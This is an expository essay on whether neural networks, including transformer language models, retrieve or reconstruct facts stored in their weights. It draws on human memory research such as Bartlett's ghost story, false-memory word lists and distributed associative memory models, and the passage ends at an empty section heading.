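# Retrieval versus reconstruction in recalling facts from neural network weights

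## What retrieval and reconstruction mean, and how a network holds what it learned

Retrieval and reconstruction are two accounts of how a memory system recalls something it has learned. In the retrieval account, the system stores the item and finds it again when needed. In the reconstruction account, it stores less than the full item and works the item out again using what it stored, information about similar things, and the question. Psychologists and philosophers debated which account fits human memory long before large language models existed. The same question now applies to artificial neural networks, which learn from text and later answer questions without access to it.

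Suppose we ask a language model with no search tool or documents, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" The answer is the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. According to Radio X's *Liam Gallagher* (2020), the band had been rehearsing in the club's basement and got a slot upstairs on 18 August 1991, supporting Sweet Jesus. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same question as an example of a simple fact that should need no chain of reasoning.

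If the model answers correctly, we could say that it fetched a stored answer, or that it generated the answer and had no such item to fetch. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues for the first description using a chatbot that writes a biography of the basketball player Michael Jordan. The prompt does not contain the biography, so the model seems to be retrieving stored information. *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (2026) attributes a view of the second kind to the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz, for whom the accumulated record of language is a space of statistical relations with no fixed addresses or stored meanings, only tendencies that guide what comes next. Barenholtz's claim concerns the meanings of words. Extended to facts, it would imply that the model has no entry for the Boardwalk, only a tendency to produce that name after certain other words.

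### Four marks of retrieval

Both descriptions are too loose to test as they stand. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines retrieval as accessing or recovering stored information, which doesn't specify how much of the answer must be stored. The causal theory of memory, from philosophy, is stricter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) explains it, an experience must leave a stored representation, called a trace, that exists continuously until the moment of remembering and contributes to what the person recalls.

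That requirement suggests four marks of retrieval. *Specificity* means that the system holds information about the particular item, such as the venue of Oasis's first gig, beyond what it holds about bands and clubs in general. *Persistence* means that this information lasts from one use to the next. *Selection* means that the cue, the input that prompts recall, picks out the item and adds nothing to it. *Determination* means that the stored information alone fixes the content of the output. In reconstruction, by contrast, the recalled content comes from item-specific information together with general regularities, other items and the cue.

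A database has all four marks. In a table of bands with a column for the first gig, the row for Oasis contains "the Boardwalk". That row is on the disk whether or not anyone queries it. A query finds the row by the band's name and returns the content of the cell, letter for letter. If someone deletes the row, the query returns nothing rather than the name of a likely Manchester club.

Now take a person who has never read about the gig but knows that Oasis rehearsed in the basement of the Boardwalk. That person may well guess that the band first played upstairs, and the guess would be right. Specificity is missing, since nothing in the person's memory concerns the first gig. (The case also shows that specificity depends on how one draws the boundaries of the item: the knowledge about the basement is specific to Oasis, though not to the gig.)

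Language models make inferences like this too, and a correct answer does not show whether the model made one. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The model may have learned in training where Lindgren was born, or it may have guessed because the name looks Swedish. To collect clear cases of the shortcut, they put invented names into sentence templates. No model can have memorised facts about people who do not exist, yet each of the three models they tested gave thousands of confident answers. They counted an answer as confident if it stayed among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt.

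They also re-examined 1,209 completions that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, gets right and that earlier researchers had treated as recall. They judged that 510 of these probably rested on shortcuts. In another count, the model had probably never memorised 365 completions, judging by how few people read the relevant Wikipedia pages. Page views are a rough proxy and the counts are estimates, but the numbers are too large to ignore. A right answer about the Boardwalk is therefore not, on its own, evidence of specificity. Calderon and colleagues account for this with a category called "inference without encoding", which covers facts that a model gets right only when it reasons first, and fails to reproduce even when the prompt repeats the passage leading up to them.

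Most remembering falls somewhere between the database and the guess, because each mark comes in degrees. McClelland, in *Parallel Distributed Processing Models of Memory*, describes a small network that holds descriptions of the members of two gangs. Each person has a unit, which is connected to units for properties such as his age, education and occupation. If the connection between a man named Lance and "burglar" is removed, activating his name still activates his other properties. Those properties activate the units of men who resemble him, who are all burglars, so the network fills in "burglar" for Lance too, which happens to be correct. The rest of the output is specific to Lance, but the output does not show that his occupation was filled in from other men.

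Determination is also a matter of degree. Once a theory lets recall add content that was absent from the original experience, the share that does come from the experience can be anything from all of it to none, and there is no meaningful place to draw the line, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Selection weakens when a cue fits several items. When only the name of one gang, the Jets, is activated, McClelland's network produces a typical Jet who is in his twenties, single, and has a junior high school education, although no actual Jet has all the typical properties. Persistence can also be partial, since a network that spreads each memory over many connections may lose some of them and still recall quite well.

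### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

Whether a language model's answer has each of these marks depends on what the model is made of. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes on the result. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the standard account of training, in which an algorithm runs through examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The weights stay fixed after training, while activations, the temporary values of units or vectors of units, are computed anew for each input. So anything a model without tools or documents retains from the texts about Oasis is in its weights. Persistence is therefore easy to establish, and the argument is about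 the other three marks.

Nobody types the Boardwalk into the weights. A language model learns by next-token prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network computes

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. Where a training text reads "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", training shifts the weights so that the name becomes more probable after those words. An enormous number of other sentences shift the same weights. This stage, pretraining, yields a model that continues text in plausible ways. A further stage, post-training, adapts it to conversation, so that it responds to a question about Oasis with an answer and not with more questions.

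*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a trained model in neutral terms, as a fixed set of weights that encode information derived from the training data. That information determines how probable each sequence of tokens is. Millière and Buckner reject the argument, made by some, that a system trained to predict words does nothing else and so can hold no facts. They call this inference the redescription fallacy, because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does.

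Retrieval alone does not explain how language models produce text. They reproduce some training passages word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. A machine that worked only by retrieval would be like Blockhead, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds conversations by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges.

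The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It first turns each token into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token. This vector begins a running total, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention, one part of each transformer block, moves information between positions: for each token, it computes a weighted mix of information from the token itself and those before it. The other part, the MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), transforms each token's vector separately. In symbols, with $x$ for one token's residual stream and some normalisation steps left out, a block performs two additions:

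$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(x,\ \text{earlier tokens})$$

$$x \leftarrow x + W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

Here $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ are matrices of weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that suppresses weak or spurious signals.

Beckmann follows the words "Michael Jordan plays" through these parts. "Michael" and "Jordan" start in separate residual streams, and neither alone identifies the player. An attention head, one of several attention units that work in parallel, carries information about "Michael" into the stream of "Jordan". In the MLP layer, $W_{\text{up}}$ responds strongly to the two together. $W_{\text{down}}$ then adds what training has linked to that combination, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". A second attention head carries this to the stream of "plays", where the model predicts "basketball" as the likely next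 token.

On this picture, recall has all four marks. The link from Michael Jordan to basketball is specific to him, and it remains in the weights even when the model isn't processing anything about him. His name only triggers the link, and the weights supply the content. For this reason, researchers often describe MLP layers as a store of facts, with vectors used to look up entries. But Beckmann offers the example as an idealisation. It gives each feature, such as "plays basketball", its own unit, whereas real networks spread many features over the same units.

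Experiments on recall usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Saynova and colleagues give the example (Tokyo, *capital-of*, Japan), and the venue of Oasis's first gig can be written as (Oasis, *first-gig-venue*, the Boardwalk). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the object. Triples make facts easy to count, and a researcher can vary them by keeping the sentence and swapping the subject.

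Triples also leave things out. Calderon and colleagues, who took their facts from ordinary Wikipedia text, found relations that were too complex for a single label, so they define a fact more loosely, as a proposition that involves an ordered pair of entities. A model can also get the object right without having learned the relation. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) raises this problem for an early test called LAMA, in which a model might link Dante to Florence merely because the two names often occur together. A model could link Oasis to the Boardwalk for the same reason, even if its weights held nothing about a *first* gig. Triples are a notation, and researchers have to test by experiment whether anything in the network corresponds to them.

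### Recall from the weights and reading from the prompt

A model can also answer the Oasis question if someone has pasted the Radio X article into the prompt. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by where the information is stored. Parametric memory is knowledge in the weights. Activation memory is what the network computes while it reads the supplied text. In a transformer, this is a set of vectors that the model caches for later tokens to use.

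Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, writes that weights change only through training or editing, while the context is exact but disappears when the session ends. Jumle gave two small Qwen models personal facts such as "My dog's name is Pepper". With the sentence in the prompt, 96 and 98% of replies to tasks that needed the fact used it correctly and coherently. The models drew the answer from the position in the prompt where the name appeared. Jumle then removed the sentence and, in a new session, added back only the average change it had caused in the activations. Correct use fell to 15% at best, and when the change was added at higher strength, a typical reply repeated "Pepper" over and over. Jumle argues that attention works out anew what each question needs from the text, which a fixed average cannot do.

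The discussion below covers only recall from the weights, not systems that search outside the model. Similar terms are used for both, which can cause confusion. *Retrieval*-augmented generation fetches documents from an external store and places them in the prompt. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) has both key words in its title, but it is about how software agents search notes kept outside the model.

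A model's memorised facts can conflict with its prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that state a falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital. On average, the models gave the memorised capital about 30% of the time. The rate depended heavily on how the question was worded. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that begins "Of course" changed the rate by 95 percentage points.

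The wording here affects whether the answer follows the false statement in the prompt or the weights. The result does not show that wording changes what the weights supply, so the cue may still merely pick out an item, as selection holds. Calderon and colleagues compared close-to-source and natural phrasings without a false statement in the prompt, and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests across 13 models. Reversing the question, so that it names the club and asks for the band, did make recall harder for nearly all the models.

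With tools and documents excluded, the disagreement over the Boardwalk involves three questions. The first is whether the weights contain something specific to this gig or only regularities from which the answer follows. The second is what happens during recall, after the model receives the question and before it outputs the name. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes both as unsolved for generative models in general, with no account yet of what the models store, where they store it and how it produces anything new.

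The two descriptions may not compete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moderate versions of them may be compatible for human memory, because someone who believes in storage can accept that recall adds to what was stored, and someone who believes in construction still needs stored material to build with. For networks, Beckmann raises a further doubt about his own account. One can describe any multiplication by a weight matrix as retrieving stored vectors or as combining the inputs, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

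## Reconstruction in human memory

The case that people construct their memories began with the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who ran his first experiments between 1913 and 1916 and published them in his book *Remembering* in 1932. Earlier researchers, following Hermann Ebbinghaus, studied memory with nonsense syllables such as SEH and RUP because these have no meaning and so are all alike. Wagoner (2015) explains in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* that Bartlett thought this removed what was worth studying, since people normally remember by connecting new material to what they already know, so he gave his participants a story instead.

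### Bartlett's ghost story

Bartlett picked "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, because it lacks the kind of order that educated English readers expect. Two young men go down to a river to hunt seals, and five men in a canoe invite them to join a raid. One refuses because he might die and his relatives do not know where he is. The other goes. During the fight he hears the warriors say that he is wounded, but he feels nothing, and he decides that they are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

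His participants read it twice, wrote it down about 15 minutes later, and wrote it down again at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years. DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reproduces part of a version that one participant wrote after 20 hours. In it, the canoe has become a boat and the town of Kalama is "Kaloma". The man who stays behind does so "on the ground of family ties", and the ghosts are the enemy, not the hero's companions. Yet something black still comes out of the hero's mouth, and the last line is almost the same as in the original. The participant could have supplied the boat from general knowledge about rivers, but could only have got the black thing from the story.

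Wagoner lists the changes that Bartlett saw most often. "Hunting seals" became "fishing", and by the second attempt more than half the participants had turned the canoes into boats. Participants garbled proper names and then dropped them. They left out whatever seemed strange or found a reason for it, which Bartlett called rationalisation. One participant, puzzled by the ghosts, concluded that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan. The largest changes came in the first written version, which set the form of the later ones.

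Bartlett explained all this with the notion of a schema, an active organisation of a person's past reactions and experience, which gives new material its setting. Later researchers made the notion more definite. According to Samiei, Precup and Richards, in *The Schema Spectrum*, David Rumelhart proposed in 1980 that a schema consists of slots, such as the number of bedrooms in a schema for houses, which each particular case fills with values. Early AI researchers gave such slots default values. This would explain how someone who remembers a trip to the river but has forgotten the seals ends up recalling fish, since the slot remains and the usual value fills it.

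Bartlett also passed the story from person to person, as in the game of Telephone. In one chain, "something black" became a black thing that flew out of the man's mouth, then his soul, then his spirit, until the last version mentioned only that he died. This is Bartlett's most striking result, but it provides little evidence about what happens to one person's memory. *Bartlett revisited* compared the two procedures directly, using word lists. Recall of the studied words stayed constant when the same person recalled a list repeatedly, but declined markedly when people passed the list along a chain.

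Bartlett's experiments have been severely criticized. He gave few numbers and no statistics, and the psychologist Henry Roediger complained that the book did not contain one true experiment. Wagoner replies that psychologists of the 1910s worked by studying single cases closely. This is a fair historical point, but it leaves open how common the changes are. Bartlett also had not stressed accuracy, so participants may have knowingly made things up to produce a good story instead of trying to remember. In 1967, Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson told people to write down only what they were sure of, and found few errors. But they tested people immediately after the story and counted only extreme departures from it, so writing "boat" instead of "canoe" did not count as an error.

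Contrary to Bartlett, other researchers had found that recall improves with repeated testing. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, attributed the disagreement mainly to the time between tests. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, then followed Bartlett's procedure closely, testing participants after 15 minutes, a week and six months. Participants forgot more and more of the story, and distortions made up a growing share of what they did write. At long delays they also added statements that were not in the story. Wagoner reports that strict instructions helped on the first test, but that the advantage had gone a week later. Bartlett's main observation therefore holds, at least for long delays.

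One of the less famous follow-ups is harder to explain as simple reconstruction. In 1955, Kay read the original aloud again after each attempt, so that participants could hear their mistakes. Their next version still closely resembled their own previous one. If they had been rebuilding the story each time from a schema and whatever they had last heard, the corrections should have had more effect. It seems more likely that each participant had stored a lasting memory of their own wrong version.

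### Words that were never on the list

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, showed that people misremember even plain lists of words. Psychologists had long assumed that people would not interpret such a list as they would a strange story, and would recall it accurately or not at all. Roediger and McDermott revived an experiment that James Deese had published in 1959 and almost everyone had ignored. Psychologists now call the procedure the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) paradigm.

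Roediger read six lists of 12 words to 36 students. One list was "table, sit, legs, seat, soft, desk, arm, sofa, wood, cushion, rest, stool". People commonly associate all of these words with "chair", which was not on the list. After each list, the students wrote down the words they remembered, having been told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also "recalled" the missing word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. All other wrong words together appeared for only 14% of the lists, so the students were not guessing wildly.

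In a later recognition test, the students had to say whether each word had been on a list and how sure they were.

| Type of word | Judged to have been on a list | Judged so with certainty |
|---|---|---|
| On a list | 86% | 75% |
| Missing word, such as "chair" | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related, not on a list | 21% | close to 0% |
| Unrelated, not on a list | 2% | close to 0% |

False recall rose to 55% in a second experiment, which used 24 lists of 15 words. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists designed to produce this effect and found that some worked much better than others.

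Deese had already found out what makes a list effective. He measured how readily the words on each list bring the missing word to mind when people simply say the first thing they think of. This correlated at 0.87 with how often other people falsely recalled the missing word. So the word comes from its links to other items, much as McClelland's network filled in "burglar" for Lance from the men who resembled him. It also tended to come late. Only 2% of the false recalls fell in the first fifth of what a student wrote, and 63% fell in the last fifth. Perhaps students first wrote down what they had kept and then added what it suggested. (They also had instructions to start with the last few words they had heard, which must account for some of this.)

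False recall of this kind is a very clear case of reconstruction, since the student has no trace of hearing "chair" to retrieve. But the error still depends on traces of the other words, because a student who had retained nothing from the list would have no reason to write "chair" rather than "needle".

### Questions that change the answer

Elizabeth Loftus, an American psychologist, studied how information received after an event affects memory of it. In 1974 she and John Palmer showed 150 people a film of a traffic accident. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and another 50 how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other. They did not ask the remaining 50 about speed. A week later, Loftus and Palmer asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass, though there was none in the film. In the "smashed" group 16 people said they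 had, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group not asked about speed.

Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. The difference is real, although two thirds of the "smashed" group still gave the right answer. It is less clear what the effect tells us about storage. The word "smashed" may have altered the trace of the film, or the trace may have stayed the same and people combined it with the suggestion of a violent crash when they answered.

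Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza found a way to separate these possibilities in 1985. A witness might see a thief with a hammer and later read that it was a screwdriver. When asked to choose between the two, many witnesses pick the screwdriver. McCloskey and Zaragoza had them choose between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. The misled witnesses did about as well as people who had read nothing false. If the screwdriver had replaced the hammer in memory, they should have done worse. Roediger and McDermott likewise note that the size of the effect depends on the method of testing. At least some of these errors therefore come from how people use an intact memory.

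### Memories that are stored but out of reach

The memory researcher Endel Tulving distinguished between *available* memories, which a person still has in store, and *accessible* memories, which the person can recall with the cues at hand. Someone who fails to recall a word may have lost it, or may only need a better cue. To find out, an experimenter can have people learn words from several categories, let them recall freely, and then give them the category names. People typically then produce words they had missed. The cue "fruit" would also help someone who simply guesses "apple", but guessing can't easily explain success with less obvious words. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models.

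Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, take the idea much further. They argue that there is no decisive evidence that people ever permanently lose stored information, and that memory is limited mainly by retrieval rather than storage. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity range from $10^7$ to $10^{15}$ bits, and estimates of total sensory input range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ bits. These ranges are too wide to prove much, and Gershman and colleagues put more weight on behavioural evidence.

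People recall a smaller proportion of a list as it grows from 5 to 20 words. People also remember things for decades, which would be impossible if the brain were so full that new words had to push out old ones within minutes. Richard Shiffrin had people learn a series of lists and then recall the one before the latest. Their recall depended on the length of the list they were recalling, not the length of the latest one. Interference between words on the same list during recall explains this better than new words displacing old ones.

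Berens and colleagues taught people to connect words with locations. Over time, people recalled fewer of the locations, but those they did recall were as precise as before. Gershman and colleagues conclude that memories become inaccessible without becoming less precise. The apparent conflict with Bergman and Roediger's finding that distortion grew with delay may come from the difference between locations and stories. A location is a single item, and general knowledge can't fill it in. A story has many parts, so when some become inaccessible, the reader can fill the gaps from a schema. The same loss of access could therefore make people forget a location but misremember a story, for example by recalling a fishing trip.

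To explain how something can be in store and yet out of reach, Gershman and colleagues use a key-value memory. Each experience leaves two vectors. The key serves to find the memory, and the value holds its content. They compare the key to an entry in a book's index, which helps a reader find the page but does not hold the text. In the simplest version, the memory adds the product of each key $k_n$ and its value $v_n$ to a single matrix $M$. A cue, here called a query $q$, then produces the output

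$$\hat{v} = qM = \sum_n (q \cdot k_n)\, v_n .$$

The key-value memory compares the query with every key and returns a sum of all the values, each weighted by how well its key matches. Other versions exaggerate the differences between good and poor matches. If one key matches far better than the rest, the output is close to a single stored value, which is retrieval. If several keys match about equally well, the memory reconstructs, and its output is a blend that may not correspond to anything the system ever learned.

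Gershman and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, holds the keys, and that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the values. They also simulated forgetting by training a small neural network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, which it did with about 99% accuracy, and then to tell T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy on the digits fell to about 9%, but its weights still included the small changes from the digit training. When they multiplied those changes by a large enough factor, the network could classify digits again without retraining.

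This shows that the second task had masked the first rather than erased it, but not that any ordinary cue could bring the digits back. Boosting the weight changes made while learning the digits requires knowing what those changes were, which can't be determined from the final weights. In effect, the experimenters needed a record of the earlier training, which a forgetful person doesn't have. The broader claim about the brain has a similar weakness, because no experiment could rule out that some untried cue would bring back a forgotten memory. The recoveries make a good case that much forgetting is loss of access, but they can't show that all of it is. Gershman and colleagues describe the links they draw between machine learning and the brain as speculative.

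### What a generated memory still needs

A working system that recalls by generating would be the strongest challenge to the idea of storage. Eleanor Spens and Neil Burgess built one in *A Generative Model of Memory Construction and Consolidation* (2024). Its first part, which represents the hippocampus, stores an event after a single exposure and can complete it from a fragment. Random input makes this part replay the events it holds, and the replays train a second network, which represents the neocortex. The second network learns to compress each event into a short list of numbers and to expand that list back into the full scene. Samiei and colleagues describe this kind of arrangement as a fast-learning hippocampus that acts as teacher to a generative neocortex. The trained network can rebuild particular episodes and produce new ones that look typical.

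Recall in this model is fully reconstructive. The generative network supplies whatever is predictable about a scene, so its output drifts towards the typical, as the memories of Bartlett's participants did with the canoes. The model still has to store the weights of the generative network, which hold the regularities. For a particular event, it also has to store the short list of numbers that specifies which scene to generate, and the details that the network would not have predicted. With enough replay, the generative network can reconstruct the event without the hippocampal copy, but only because training on the event has changed its weights. The model saves space because it does not have to keep a separate copy of everything predictable.

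Theorists of reconstruction reached the same conclusion by argument. Ulric Neisser, who did much to revive Bartlett's ideas in the 1960s, compared remembering to rebuilding a dinosaur from a few bones, and accepted that some fragments of the original experience must be stored. William Brewer and Glenn Nakamura argued in 1984 that schemas alone cannot explain memory, because they leave no way to recall anything unique to one episode. Bartlett's participants, for example, could not have remembered the black thing from schemas alone.

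Bartlett did not really hold the pure reconstruction theory either, although he sometimes wrote as if he did. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall contrast his sweeping summaries, such as the remark that remembering is "hardly ever really exact", with cases in the same book. One woman recalled two proper names from the story about ten years later, and Bartlett conceded that such recall looks very much like the re-excitation of a trace. He also described a Swazi herdsman who could give the exact details of past cattle deals. Ost and Costall suggest that later textbooks reduced Bartlett's account to a simpler and more familiar version, as his participants had done with the ghosts in the story.

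Reconstruction is therefore compatible with traces, as the moderate versions of both accounts allow, and probably requires them. People often add to what they stored, which is evidence against determination, one of the four marks of retrieval, in human memory. The human evidence does little to undermine two of the other marks, specificity and persistence.

### Remembered events and known facts

Almost all of this evidence is about events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates episodic memory, for things a person has experienced, from semantic memory, for facts, such as that Descartes died in Sweden. The students who wrote "chair" were wrong about what they had heard a few minutes before, not about chairs. Loftus's participants were wrong about one film, and Bartlett's about one text they had read on one occasion.

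Knowing the venue of Oasis's first gig differs from remembering the ghost story, because a person can know the venue without remembering where they learned it, and may have come across it many times. According to Ost and Costall, Bartlett thought that when people meet the same material often enough, they stop rebuilding it and simply repeat it. If he was right, recalling well-known facts should look more like retrieval than recalling the ghost story does, and this should be less true of obscure ones.

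A few experiments do test facts. Psychologists give people difficult general-knowledge questions and ask those who cannot answer how likely they are to recognise the answer if they see it. Gershman and colleagues report that these "feelings of knowing" predict later recognition, though not perfectly. People can also say whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it. Gershman and colleagues take this to mean that a question can match a key before the value comes to mind, or even if it never does. The feeling can mislead, since familiar words in the question strengthen it without improving recall. Still, these studies are closer to the Oasis question than the ghost story or the car crash is. Samiei and colleagues suggest that language models arguably have only a large store of semantic knowledge, so a model may have no original episode to check the answer against.

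## Many memories in one set of weights

The key-value memory that Gershman and colleagues describe adds every experience to a single matrix. This is superposed storage, in which the same weights hold the traces of many items. The memory's output can be close to one stored value or a blend of several, depending on how much the keys overlap.

### Adding two memories together

The simplest network that stores memories this way is the linear associator. It has a layer of input units, a layer of output units, and a weighted connection from every input to every output. The cue, called the key $k$, is a vector of activations on the inputs, and the pattern to recall, called the value $v$, is a vector of activations on the outputs. To store a pair, the network adds the product of the activations at the two ends of each connection to that connection's weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's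 *Connectionism* calls this Hebb's rule, after Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active at once.

Taken together, the changes for one pair form a matrix $v k^\top$, called the outer product of the two vectors. Adding these matrices gives the same kind of memory as before, written here with column vectors:

$$W = \sum_n v_n k_n^\top, \qquad Wq = \sum_n (k_n \cdot q)\, v_n .$$

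Suppose $k_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ stands for Oasis's first gig and $k_2 = (0.8,\ -0.6)$ for another band's. Both keys have length 1. Let $v_1 = (1,\ -1)$ stand for the Boardwalk and $v_2 = (1,\ 1)$ for some other club. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & -1.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both memories contribute to all four weights, so no single weight holds the Boardwalk. Yet $Wk_1$ is exactly $(1,\ -1)$. The overlap between the keys, $k_1 \cdot k_2$, is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so the other band's club drops out of the sum.

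Two questions about Manchester bands would probably have more in common than that. If the keys have an overlap of 0.3, the cue for Oasis returns

$$Wk_1 = v_1 + 0.3\,v_2 = (1.3,\ -0.7).$$

This is still closer to the Boardwalk than to the other club, so a system that picks the nearest club gets the right answer. But interference adds up. If five other bands all started at that other club, and each of their keys has an overlap of 0.3 with the key for Oasis, the cue returns $v_1 + 1.5\,v_2$ and the system names the wrong club. *Perspectives in Memory Research* lists interference between stored items, especially related ones, as a severe limitation of such matrix models.

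With Hebb's rule, then, recall has determination when the keys don't overlap, and less of it the more they do.

Better training can remove some of this interference. Hebb's rule adds the same amount whether or not the network already gives the right answer. The delta rule instead changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the correct output and the network's actual output. With a step size of 1, the change is $(v - Wk)\,k^\top$.

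If the keys again have an overlap of 0.3 and the network is trained on Oasis, then on the other band, the Oasis cue returns $0.91\,v_1 + 0.3\,v_2$, because training on the second band changed the output for Oasis. Training on Oasis again corrects this but slightly disturbs the output for the other band. If training keeps alternating, each correction is 0.3 times the size of the one before, and in the end both cues return exactly the right club. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the delta rule will always eventually find weights that give the right answer for every pair, provided that such weights exist.

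### Rover, Fido and the typical dog

In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) built a model of memory based on the delta rule. Psychologists at the time disagreed about what people keep after seeing many members of a category. Some thought people store a prototype, which is a summary such as a typical dog. Others thought people store every example. McClelland and Rumelhart argued that one set of weights could serve as both kinds of memory.

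In their network, every unit has a connection to every other unit. Activations range from −1 to +1. A pattern arrives as external input, $e_i$ for unit $i$, and each unit also receives internal input from the others, $\sum_j w_{ij} a_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $i$. If the total is positive, the unit's activation moves towards +1. If it is negative, the activation moves towards −1. A decay term pulls it back towards 0. The units update again and again until the pattern settles, for which the simulations allow 50 cycles. (Hopfield networks, which come next, also recall by settling.) Then the weights change:

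$$\Delta w_{ij} = S\,\Big(e_i - \sum_j w_{ij} a_j\Big)\, a_j ,$$

where $S$ sets the size of the step. The external input serves as the right answer. Training adjusts the weights until the other units supply each unit with the same input that it gets from outside. Once they do, part of a pattern is enough to bring back the rest.

The trace of an experience in this model is the whole set of weight changes it causes. Recall partially restores an earlier pattern of activation when the network is given a fragment of it. McClelland and Rumelhart trained eight units ten times on one pattern, then ten times on another as unlike it as possible. Learning the second pattern did not change the network's response to the first. When the weights hold a single pattern, activating any one unit can bring back at least a faint version of it, but as more patterns are stored, it generally takes a larger fragment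 to pick one out.

Their next simulations model a little boy who sees dogs. The network has 24 units, eight for a dog's name and 16 for its appearance. In one, the boy meets 50 dogs once each. Every dog has a different name, and its appearance is a random distortion of the same prototype. The network learns the prototype well but does not link it to any name.

In another simulation, the boy also repeatedly sees two particular dogs, Rover next door and Fido at his grandmother's house. He sees other dogs in the park, which his father calls just "dog". To make each park dog, McClelland and Rumelhart gave every visual unit of the prototype a 20% chance of changing sign, so about three of the 16 units typically differed. Rover and Fido were also distortions of the prototype, but they stayed the same each time he saw them. The weights changed after each presentation, and most of that change decayed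 before the next one. After 50 cycles of training, McClelland and Rumelhart gave the network each name alone and looked at the visual units.

| Name given as cue | What the network had seen with that name | What it recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | A new distortion of the prototype each time | The prototype |
| Fido | The same dog each time, two visual units away from the prototype | Fido |
| Rover | The same dog each time, one visual unit away from the prototype | Rover |

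The recalled activations were weaker than the originals, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 in size, but every unit had the right sign. Recall also worked from appearance to name, even for Rover, whose appearance differs from the typical dog's in only one of 16 units. Training had made the weights especially strong from that unit to the parts of the name that distinguish "Rover" from "dog".

McClelland and Rumelhart thus take a position between the two accounts. The network stores Rover as changes to weights that also serve Fido and every dog in the park, so it holds no copy of him. But those changes are enough to recreate a replica of Rover rather than just the typical dog. In a related simulation with dogs and cats, a fragment that fitted both produced a mixture of the two.

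McClelland and Rumelhart chose these patterns, which are strings of plus and minus ones, and they acknowledge that the model can learn a set of patterns only if each unit's input is predictable from a weighted sum of the other units' activations. But they also tested the model against human results by simulating seven of Bruce Whittlesea's experiments, in which participants copied out letter strings and then identified strings that flashed up briefly. In one experiment, practice raised the chance of identifying a letter by 27 percentage points for strings that participants had copied, 16 points for new strings equally close to the prototype, and 3 points for strings far from it. The model put the three in the same order and matched the direction of all the other differences within each experiment.

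In the simulations, a few examples that differed greatly from the prototype and came up repeatedly stayed distinct in the network's memory. When there were many examples and each came up only once, the prototype dominated recall. McClelland and Rumelhart suggest that knowledge of facts could likewise be what remains when many experiences overlap. If someone reads about Oasis and the Boardwalk in several sources, the link between the band and the club builds up, while the links to the individual sources cancel out. That would explain how a person can know the venue without remembering where they read about it.

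McClelland later made a stronger claim. McClelland, in *Memory as a Constructive Process*, concludes from shared weights that there is "no possibility of retrieving a specific memory", and that remembering is always constructive. The premise is right for these networks, but the conclusion doesn't follow if retrieval means that item-specific information fixes the output. The two non-overlapping keys share all their weights, and each still returns its own value exactly. McClelland has a better case for ordinary memories, whose cues do overlap. (Whether something mixed into shared weights still counts as an individual trace is a further question, for later.)

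### Storing separately and blending at recall

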